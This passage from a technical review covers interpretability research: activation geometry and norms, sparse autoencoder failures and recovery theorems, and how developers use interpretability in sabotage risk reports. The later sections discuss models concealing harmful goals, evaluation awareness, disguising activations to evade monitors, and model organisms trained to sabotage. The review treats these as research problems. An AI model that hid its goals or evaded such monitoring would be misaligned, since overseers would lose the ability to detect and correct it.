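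Part of the step pattern might come from the output, because a model has seven tokens for the days and none for the points between them. Removing those tokens from the comparison weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it. The steps were smoother when Gupta and colleagues moved the activation near the end of the network, where an earlier study had found continuous change.

A regular shape is therefore weak evidence about what a model computes. Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which such shapes arise from regularities in the data, and one in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't use the circle to calculate. The interventions on addition are stronger evidence than the helix's appearance because they test whether the model uses the helix.

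Curves contradict some versions of the linear representation hypothesis but not others. As Csordás and colleagues explain, the version that became popular in 2022 claims both that features are directions and that each feature is one-dimensional. Circles and helices contradict the second claim. But a circle lies in a plane, and researchers can find that plane and swap its contents using a rotation that assigns two directions to "day of the week". Linear tools still work if researchers allow a feature more than one dimension. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 version, has since argued that the claim about directions matters more. Onion representations contradict even the wider version that allows multidimensional features, because no choice of subspaces separates one position in the sequence from the others.

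### What the length of an activation carries

The onion result comes from GRUs. Several 2026 studies examine whether magnitude matters in transformers, and most measure the norm, or length, of the whole activation.

The design of a transformer gives a reason to expect little. Before each attention or MLP component, most recent models rescale the activation $x$, which has $d$ numbers, by a step known as RMSNorm:

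$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\odot g,$$

where $g$ is a fixed vector of weights. Doubling $x$ changes nothing that the component reads. The norm still has an indirect effect, because each component adds its output to the original $x$. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns an activation of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but one of length 20 by only 14. A longer activation is harder for later layers to turn.

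Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained separate linear probes for each concept on the raw activation, the activation rescaled to length 1, and the norm alone. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Rescaling never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. Probes on the norm alone scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing gives about 50%. This also held for Gemma-2-9B, whose norms vary several times more than those of the other models.

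The norm did affect steering. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a concept, then made them 20% longer without changing their direction. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of 1.8. Scores for the concept changed by at most 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried. But the steering had already multiplied perplexity by about 150, so the model was still badly damaged. With more moderate steering, longer activations reduced the increase in perplexity from 8-fold to 6-fold.

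In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the norms of activations between pairs of random tokens in Qwen3-8B. Swapping directions disturbed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping norms at the layer they studied most closely, and 87 to 2,560 times as much across three layers.

These ratios depend heavily on the comparison. Swapping the directions of two tokens' activations replaces everything the activations contain about the text, while swapping their norms often changes little because the norms are similar. In a second test, Naihin and Stambler compared substituting a random direction with scaling the norm by factors between 0.5 and 5. The ratio was then only 2.2 at layer 9, 3.5 at layer 18 and 11.6 at layer 27. It grows with depth in both tests, which fits the norm's indirect effect, since fewer layers remain in which a longer or shorter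 activation could make a difference.

### One study that finds separate roles

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, made the comparison between direction and length fairer by moving each activation the same distance in both cases. In eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, where activations have a length of about 15 to 25, they either rotated each activation at constant length or rescaled it.

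| Distance moved | Increase in prediction loss, rotation | Increase in prediction loss, rescaling | Agreement accuracy, rotation | Agreement accuracy, rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 | – | – |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 7.061 | 3.262 | 77.1% | 56.0% |

Rotations increased the loss, which measures errors in predicting the next token, by up to 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. Rescaling did more harm to subject–verb agreement, on which the unaltered model scores 89.5%. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and magnitude have partly distinct roles. Restoring the original attention outputs undid more of the damage from rotation, and restoring the normalisation outputs undid more of the damage from rescaling. Each repair undid less than a third of the damage.

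Surprisingly, a rotation of distance 5 multiplies perplexity by more than 40 but barely reduces the model's accuracy on verb agreement. This result needs replication because it rests on 200 sentence pairs for one grammatical rule. The proposed explanation is that the norm reflects how deep a word lies in the structure of the sentence, but the correlation between the two is only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

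Other models gave different results. In OPT-1.3B, rotation again caused far more loss than rescaling, but repairing attention now helped more after rescaling than after rotation. In TinyLlama, rescaling caused about five times as much loss as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the difference comes from RMSNorm, which TinyLlama uses and Pythia does not. But Qwen3-8B also uses RMSNorm, and Naihin and Stambler found that direction matters more in that model. Vardhan and Teja limit their conclusion to the Pythia family, which seems right.

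They also found that the norm contains some information. A probe on the norm alone identified a word's part of speech 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 81.6% for a probe on direction alone.

### The scale of one component

None of these experiments tests for an onion representation. For example, a model could represent the tokens "cat" and "dog" along two perpendicular directions and store their order by magnitude, with the earlier token at scale 1 and the later one at 0.4.

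| Order | Activation | Norm | Activation at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | (1, 0.4) | 1.08 | (0.93, 0.37) |
| dog, cat | (0.4, 1) | 1.08 | (0.37, 0.93) |

The order depends entirely on the scales, but the norm is the same in both cases, so a probe on the norm would predict the order no better than chance. Rescaling to length 1 would lose no information about the order because it preserves the ratio of the two scales. Exchanging directions, but not norms, would change the order. A model that used magnitude coding throughout could therefore produce all the results that seem to favour direction.

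The norm is also insensitive to small perpendicular components. If an activation has length 100 and the model adds a perpendicular component of length 5, the total length rises to only 100.12. Doubling or halving that component would barely change the norm.

The choice of concepts is also a limitation, because linear probes were already known to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity well. Studying how these features are stored can't reveal others that linear probes miss.

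*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) comes closer to the right test because it examines what individual attention heads add. One group of heads adds vectors that carry information about a token's position in the text. The size of each head's vector is only weakly related to position (the correlation is at most 0.31 in absolute value). As the position advances, the vectors follow a smooth curve in two dimensions. This is evidence against magnitude coding, but only for position information in this group of heads.

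In the weekday experiments, scale does carry information. Gupta and colleagues found that when a sentence could refer to either of two days, the activation changes mainly along the line from the centre of the circle through a day, and much less from one day towards another. Distance from the centre may therefore reflect how strongly the text indicates that day. The linear hypothesis allows this, since a feature can be present to varying degrees. An onion representation goes further, using scale to identify which feature is present.

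### How large norms distort sparse autoencoders

Even where the norm says little about a concept, it can interfere with the tools that look for concepts. A standard sparse autoencoder decides how active a feature is from the dot product of the activation $x$ with a learned vector $w$:

$$w\cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(w,x).$$

If one activation is five times as long as another in the same direction, its feature scores are five times as high, although RMSNorm makes the two identical before they reach the next component. In most current designs, only the features with the highest scores stay active, so longer activations can account for a disproportionate share of the active features.

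Naihin and Stambler replaced this score with $\|x\|^a\cos(w,x)$, apart from an adjustable scale and offset. At $a = 1$ it behaves like the usual dot product, and at $a = 0$ it ignores the norm. They trained both kinds of autoencoder on Qwen3-8B, with $a$ as a learned parameter. The two reconstructed the activations equally well overall but learned different features. Of the standard autoencoder's 64,450 active features, 55,789 had no counterpart in the new one. The quarter of tokens with the largest norms accounted for 86% of these features' activity.

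They then tested how well the best single feature could classify texts in eight tasks, such as identifying a language or a profession. Average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 81.3% with the cosine-based score. When they used only the features that both autoencoders shared, the gap almost disappeared, so most of the gain came from features that the standard autoencoder had not learned.

The features that follow the norm may still be useful for other purposes. When a language model rated samples from both dictionaries, it rated about one in five features as interpretable in each. The standard score also did better on sentiment, and the cosine-based score had no advantage in the deep layers of some models with an older kind of normalisation.

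Naihin and Stambler take the low values of $a$ as further evidence that direction is what matters, because no feature had a value above 0.5. But they started training at $a = 0$. At layer 27, the average rose from 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. Longer training might have raised it further, so these values do not show where $a$ would settle.

### One direction that hides the rest

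Some activation vectors are long because a few of their entries are extremely large. Researchers call these entries massive activations. They typically occur at a few tokens, often at the start of a text, that receive a lot of attention whatever the text is about. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of ten language models.

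This distorts the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, the share of variation it explains. Let $w_1$ be the share that lies along the dominant direction. If the autoencoder reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{total unexplained} \approx (1 - w_1) \times \text{unexplained in the rest}.$$

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variation. An autoencoder that misses 14% of the remaining variation leaves only $0.03 \times 0.14 \approx 0.4\%$ of the total unexplained, so it appears to explain 99.6%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported share explained was 99.96%, although the autoencoder missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

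The same direction also distorts the ranking of features by importance, which researchers often measure by how much removing a feature worsens the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Results were similar in four other models. Among 50 features chosen at random in these five models, only 19 to 27 would have lacked a counterpart.

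This happens because an autoencoder can rebuild one long vector in many ways. The vector (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), but also of (1, 2) and (1, −2). Different training runs produce different combinations, in which the parts that point away from the dominant direction cancel. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature looks important. Delisle and Tan confirmed this in four models, where removing only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage.

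To fix this, they subtract the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the result. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recur in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction also fell, by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested. The correction changes which features look important more than it changes the dictionary as a whole, where 44–68% of features recur.

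### Whether theory and experiment conflict

A GRU also ends in a softmax, so the log-odds between two tokens are linear in its hidden state, as they are in a transformer's last activation. The theorems about softmax may therefore seem to rule out an onion representation.

But this only concerns the token that the network outputs next. In an onion representation, that token has the largest scale, so a linear output layer can pick it out. The tokens for later steps have smaller scales, and no theorem about the last layer covers them. The experiments are therefore compatible with the theorems. The GRUs refute the extrapolation that everything in a network's activations must be linear because its outputs are, and they also refute the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks.

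It is still unknown whether the strong hypothesis holds for transformers with features of more than one dimension. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onions could occur in transformers, because language models fit a very large number of features into a relatively short activation vector, but they did not test this. They also point out that an onion only suits information that a network uses in a fixed order. Onions would be less useful in a transformer than in a GRU, because a transformer's attention heads can read from earlier tokens instead of storing a whole sequence in one vector.

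Researchers could test this directly by training small transformers to repeat a sequence without attending to the original tokens, so that all information about the sequence has to pass through a single activation. They could then compare subspace swaps with the magnitude-based intervention, as in the GRUs. Until someone does this, a failed linear search in a transformer is weak evidence that the information is missing, since linear probes also failed on the small GRUs, which did contain the information.

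## Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, unlike linear probes, need no labels. Many researchers treat the directions in an autoencoder's dictionary as the network's own features. Theorems support this view for some kinds of data, but nobody knows whether language-model activations are among them.

### The algorithm

An SAE is a network with one wide hidden layer. Its encoder computes a score for each direction in the dictionary, and a sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions, each multiplied by its remaining score:

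$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ the list of scores (the code) and $\hat h$ the reconstruction. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i .$$

The original design uses a ReLU as the sparsity rule, and the penalty $\alpha$ keeps the scores low. The popular TopK design keeps only the $k$ highest scores and needs no penalty. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses TopK with $k = 40$ and 4,096 directions for the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M.

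The claim that the directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns are the network's features is inferred from superposition. If every activation is a sum of a few feature vectors, the dictionary that represents activations most sparsely should consist of those vectors. The loss doesn't measure what the directions mean or what later layers do with the activation. Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found directions for DNA sequences and legal language in a small transformer, and others later trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

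### Merged and shrunken features

When features often occur together, the dictionary that gives the lowest reconstruction error under a sparsity limit can be the wrong one. Suppose a network represents "Paris" as (1, 0) and "France" as (0, 1), and an SAE has two directions but can use only one at a time. Of the texts that mention either, 80% mention both, 10% only Paris and 10% only France. With the true dictionary, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, so the squared error is 1 on those texts and 0.8 on average.

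If a merged direction, (0.71, 0.71), replaces "France", the SAE rebuilds "both" and "only Paris" exactly. Its squared error for "only France" is 0.5, and the average error falls to 0.05. The merged dictionary has a lower average error than the true one whenever more than 20% of these texts mention both.

Allowing two directions at a time removes this error, but a penalty on the scores can cause merging again if the dictionary has a spare third direction. Representing both features with their true directions takes a total score of 2, while using the merged direction takes only 1.41, so the penalty favors merging.

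Shrinking is a different failure, in which the directions are right but the scores are wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the activation is a single number, and one feature adds to it while another subtracts from it. If their strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is 0.2. An SAE with the correct directions, +1 and −1, reports 0.2 for the first feature and nothing for the second. No method could tell from this activation alone that the strengths were 1.0 and 0.8, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 produce the same number.

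### What the theorems assume

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove two theorems about data built from $n$ hidden features. The first says when the data determine the features at all, whatever method is used to look for them. It has four main conditions:

- Each activation is a sum of at most a small, fixed number of features, none with negative strength.
- When a feature is present, its average strength is not negligible.
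- Any two feature directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Among activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Any other decomposition that meets these conditions has nearly the same directions, though it may split a feature into several parts. The last condition, which limits how often features co-occur, is very strict. With a million features, the threshold of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.1%, so the features for "Paris" and "France" would violate it. In simulations with 256 features, where the threshold is about 6%, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that level.

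The second theorem shows that a simplified training method finds every feature, under the added conditions that the feature directions are random, all features are about equally common and often strong enough, and the SAE is extremely wide. With 384 features, three active at a time, the width formula requires over a million neurons, although Chen and colleagues used only 1,024 in their simulations. The proof needs so many because it treats neurons as learning independently. In practice, once one neuron has learned a feature, the others tend to learn different ones.

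The theorem guarantees a neuron for every feature, but it would still hold if most neurons in an SAE that wide corresponded to no feature.

Cui and colleagues study a simpler SAE without biases, in which the encoder and decoder share their weights. They assume that features occur independently and that features sharing dimensions are arranged as opposite pairs or regular polygons. The true directions then form one of the best possible dictionaries, but the scores shrink or vanish when interfering features are present together. Recovery becomes exact only as features become so rare that almost no activation contains more than one. With 4,000 features, each would have to appear in far fewer than one activation in 4,000. The result for this extreme case also allows other arrangements, provided that any two directions are at least 90 degrees apart.

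These theorems assume that activations are sums of feature vectors. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, try to derive this from training. They assume that hidden variables determine the labels through a linear map followed by softmax, and that the network reaches the lowest possible loss. If the activation has enough dimensions to represent every independent combination of variables that affects the labels, the part of it that affects the output must be linear in the variables. If at most $k$ variables are active at once and no combination of up to $2k$ cancels out, their values can also be recovered uniquely. If the activation has too few dimensions, the best network generally encodes the variables non-linearly. The result covers only the last layer before the output, whereas most SAEs are trained on middle layers.

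Nelson and colleagues define identifiability without using hidden features. They call an SAE identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the directions. They first prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. If the dictionary contains "Paris", "France" and the merged direction, the activation (1, 0.5) can be written as 1 × Paris + 0.5 × France or as 0.5 × Paris + 0.71 × merged. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly and use two directions.

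Their positive theorem requires that the reconstruction error be very small and that, for any two inputs, all the directions used by either input be nearly perpendicular to one another. The directions must also occur in varied combinations and with varied scores. Under these conditions, two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, and the remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

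### Checking the conditions

| Condition | Required by | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Few features at once | Chen and colleagues; Cui and colleagues (almost never more than one) | SAEs often use 40 or 64 directions per activation, but researchers choose this number |
| Any two features seldom occur together | Chen and colleagues | Tested only in simulations, and related concepts probably violate it |
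| All feature directions nearly perpendicular | Chen and colleagues | Hard to verify on real data, according to the same paper |
| All features about equally common | Chen and colleagues, for training | Unlikely, since the features that SAEs find differ greatly in frequency |
| No two feature directions less than 90 degrees apart | Cui and colleagues | Impossible for more than 1,536 features in 768 numbers |
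| Directions used together nearly perpendicular | Nelson and colleagues | Measured on Pythia-160M: 0.18, or 0.11 with a special penalty, where 0 is perfect |
| Reconstruction error close to zero | Nelson and colleagues | Measured on Pythia-160M: 0.15–0.18 for activations of length 1 |

The fifth row follows because at most $2d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space can all be at least 90° apart from each other.

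Researchers can measure the last two conditions because they concern the trained SAE, while the others concern features that nobody can observe. The perpendicularity score of 0.11 is about what random directions would give in a space of this size. The reconstruction error is a bigger problem, since the guarantee becomes tight only as the error approaches zero.

A recovery theorem that assumes sparse features can't show that a language model has any. An SAE returns a dictionary whatever data it receives. Nelson and colleagues' theorem doesn't assume sparse features, but it only shows that two SAEs agree with each other.

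In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on artificial data with known features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation in the activations.

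In a more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the least common in about three per million. All four designs explained 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The features occurred independently, so the pressure to merge them was probably weaker than in real text.

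### Training the same autoencoder twice

If an SAE recovered a network's features, a second one trained from a different random start should recover the same ones. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed that the two sets of features can differ substantially. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 directions and $k = 64$, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order. They counted two directions as the same feature if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

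On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). More training helped at first, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing sets of stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing sets of unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

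Unstable features don't recur individually, but they span a similar region of activation space in every run. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features account for another run's unstable features nearly as well as for those of the first run. A small simulation suggests why. Of 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, since many sets of directions describe the same plane equally well. In GPT-2, however, the effective dimension of the shared region is about 60% of the whole space, so even a random region of that size would contain much of any feature.

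The codes vary too. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues matched the directions of two TopK SAEs as closely as possible and compared which 40 directions each SAE used for the same input. The overlap corresponds to about 23 of the 40. Allowing negative scores raised it to about 31. The penalty that made the directions more nearly perpendicular then lowered it to about 28, and a more powerful encoder, which gave the smallest reconstruction error, lowered it to about 22. On artificial data, the same encoder had made the codes almost identical. Moving part of the way towards the theorem's conditions did not reliably increase agreement on this model, though the theorem may still be right that meeting them guarantees it.

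Two training runs can agree without recovering the true features, because they can share a bias, such as a preference for merging the same pair of features. SAEs with the original ReLU design were the most stable on GPT-2, with under 1% of features unstable, but they generally reconstructed the activations less well. TopK SAEs were among the least stable on GPT-2 but were the best at recovering known features in Korznikov and colleagues' simulations.

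### Interpretable features in untrained networks

As evidence for an SAE's features, researchers often show that people or models can describe them. In the automatic version, one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and a second uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights.

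In many settings, especially for the larger models, SAEs trained on random models got scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. The test can give low scores, since they fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The features in random models probably get their meaning from the text. In a random network, the word "Paris" still has a consistent effect on the activation, so an SAE can find a direction for it even though the network has learned nothing.

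Features in random networks still tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as abstract features should. The usual score doesn't capture this difference because a feature for a single word is easy to describe and so can score well. The result may not apply to every kind of data, since Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones.

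A feature that recurs across SAEs trained with different random seeds is better evidence of learned structure than one that merely has a convincing description. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, even though many features still had high interpretability scores.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

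Korznikov and colleagues also asked how much the usual benchmarks depend on what an SAE learns. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions with a dictionary or encoder frozen at random values, and with one that kept each direction close to its random starting point.

One benchmark picks the single feature that best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews. Accuracy was 70% with a fixed random dictionary, the same as with the fully trained SAE, and 65% with a fixed random encoder. Guessing gives 50%. For almost any concept, a dictionary with over 70,000 entries will contain some that match it by chance, so a good match doesn't show that the SAE learned the concept during training.

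The evidence is weaker for causal editing. This benchmark changes a feature's scores so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.72–0.74, while those with a fixed random dictionary scored 0.57–0.62. Only the version whose directions could move matched the trained SAEs. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Training can therefore add a good deal of information to the directions, so this version's success is weaker evidence about random features than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not as a verdict against SAEs.

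Other tests compare SAEs with methods that don't use them. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced a benchmark called AxBench and concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. The benchmark uses a language model to judge whether the steered text is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the intended concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than steering with an SAE.

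Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better results by choosing the features differently. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, rather than relying on automatic descriptions, and kept the 50 best matches. They also set the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas the earlier study had used one strength for all. For several forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA (which trains a small set of extra weights) had in the earlier study. It was still worse than prompting.

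This shows that some SAE features have the effects their labels suggest, but not that most do, because the 50 were selected from a very large dictionary. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, since the LoRA score comes from the earlier study's concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

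### When recovery is unnecessary

Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without labels. On this view, a direction is useful if it predicts or changes something researchers care about, even if it isn't one of the network's own features. Researchers can test this usefulness directly. Cui and colleagues reach a similar position from theory, concluding that SAEs are tools for approximation and do not faithfully recover features.

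This defence supports safety claims about a particular feature and a particular use. Suppose a company monitors conversations with an SAE feature that responds to requests for malware. If the feature catches 95% of such requests in a representative test, the company can report that figure, just as it could for an ordinary probe. The company can also claim that turning a feature down reduced a behaviour on the tested prompts. SAEs are also useful for exploration, because a surprising feature may suggest a risk nobody had thought to test for.

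The defence fails for claims about what a model lacks. A model may represent deception even if no direction in the dictionary corresponds to it, because the SAE may have missed the feature or merged it with another. In Korznikov and colleagues' realistic simulation, even the best design missed 57% of the features, mainly rare ones, and a model might deceive only rarely. The studies of massive activations found that large activation norms can distort the dictionary further. Reviewing every feature in a dictionary therefore does not cover everything the model represents.

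Turning off one SAE feature may not remove a capability, because other directions may carry the same information, just as a second circuit may produce the same behaviour after the first is disabled. Testing afterwards can show that the behaviour has disappeared on the prompts tried, but the SAE gives no guarantee about other prompts.

Merging can also make a monitor unreliable even if it performs well in testing. If "this text discusses safety tests" and "this conversation is a safety test" nearly always occur together in the training data, an SAE may give them a single direction. Researchers could label it "discusses safety tests", confirm the label on thousands of ordinary documents, and never learn that the model also represents whether it is being tested. To tell the two apart, they would need examples in which only one is present.

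## What safety cases and company risk reports ask of interpretability

To show that its AI model is safe, a company mostly has to argue that something is absent, such as a harmful goal that the model conceals during tests. Interpretability is better at supporting claims that something is present. Since 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several long arguments about the risk its models pose, and these show how a leading developer uses interpretability.

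### A tree of claims

The technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires describes how a system works, whereas a safety case has to show that the system is acceptably safe. The developer starts with one broad claim and splits it into narrower ones, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as a test result or a proof. At each split, the developer gives an argument for why the narrower claims together establish the broader one.

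Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a tree of this kind. One of its claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Roughly, this means that the company's models almost certainly don't have a seriously harmful tendency that affects most of what they do and that nobody has noticed. Four narrower claims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
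- Experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The results of the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the models, make it unlikely.

The broad claim of "very unlikely" is stronger than any of the four claims beneath it. This is reasonable only if the four can fail separately. Suppose two checks each miss one harmful model in five. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss only one harmful model in 25. If both miss the same models because those models are skilled at deception, the second check adds nothing. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current one could easily share this weakness, because both depend heavily on how models behave. Evidence from inside the model is attractive because it might fail in different cases.

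### A proposal from 2024

Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, is an early proposal for giving interpretability a central role. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards on more capable models. The post does not set out company policy. It deals with sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines the organisation that uses it. In the interpretability sketch, the developer looks for signs of sabotage in the model's activations and argues that it would have detected a model intent on sabotage.

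The developer would need evidence that the tests work. Grosse describes a contest in which one team trains a model to misbehave in a specific context and tries to get it past the tests. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately made harmful in order to study it.

The developer would also need evidence that the model can't disguise its activations. If nobody uses the test results in training, the model gets no practice at evading the tests. Grosse considers it implausible that a model could learn to disguise its activations without practice, but admits that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption and that it is unclear how to do so. Developers could at least measure the ability in a harmless setting. For example, they could ask a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as inactive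 as possible, and check whether more capable models do this better. Grosse concludes that none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes several exercises that the company has since run with model organisms. In the first, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to be subtly misaligned, and a separate group of investigators found the problem and traced its cause. This was the only major exercise in which the researchers worked extensively to make the harmful trait hard to discover. In another, an automated auditor found seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had given a model through its instructions. The automated audit also rated all four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as less aligned than the ordinary versions. In a later exercise, a person working with an automated auditor picked out three sabotaging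 models from a group that also included two harmless ones.

These results are encouraging for auditing in general, but they provide little evidence about Grosse's sketch, because the automated audits mainly studied behaviour and the models were weaker than the ones whose safety Anthropic now has to assess.

### Several person-weeks on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic first tried out this kind of report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that harmful actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it with an internal review and another by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

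The *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 reaches almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of the same month, which covers all the company's models, gives the same rating for sabotage. The argument about Opus 4.6 has four main claims:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
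2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in long-term planning, and in reasoning that nobody can read, to get ambitious sabotage past the company's safeguards.

Interpretability supports the second and third claims. Researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model's internals, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. Anthropic thinks they would probably have found a harmful goal that was active in many different contexts. It does not expect that they would have found harmful behaviour that arises only in contexts they did not study.

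A simple calculation shows why the two cases differ so much. Suppose a harmful goal is active on a share $c$ of all inputs, and researchers examine $n$ random inputs with tools that recognise the goal whenever it is active. The chance that they find it is

$$1-(1-c)^n.$$

Testing 50 inputs will find the goal 99.5% of the time if it is active on 10% of inputs, but only 0.05% of the time if it is active on one input in 100,000. Real tools miss some harmful goals, so the true chances are lower. Anthropic gives no measured detection rate for its investigation, and the word "likely" reflects the judgement of its staff.

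Anthropic also used interpretability to address evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only in tests, most of the other evidence is worthless. Researchers therefore looked for directions in activation space related to the belief that a situation is a test, and suppressed them. Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations both with and without this suppression. Other directions may still carry the same information, as with any feature that researchers turn off.

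The investigation is one of seven kinds of evidence for the third claim. Others include the model's frequent small errors, which suggest it is too unreliable to keep up a deception, and its poor results when asked to complete a secret task without attracting attention. Anthropic says it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to draw a definitive conclusion from them. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out that a person is lying.

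### METR's doubts about hidden goals

METR examined an unredacted version of the argument and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agrees that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. The reviewers accepted the first, second and fourth claims, but marked the third, that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals, as "Uncertain".

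METR thought that models could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and that Anthropic had not analysed in enough depth how this affects their behaviour. The reviewers also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so they thought it plausible that other problems had been missed too. They did not think the evidence strongly supported the third claim, and they recommended investigating evaluation awareness and disguised harmful reasoning in more depth.

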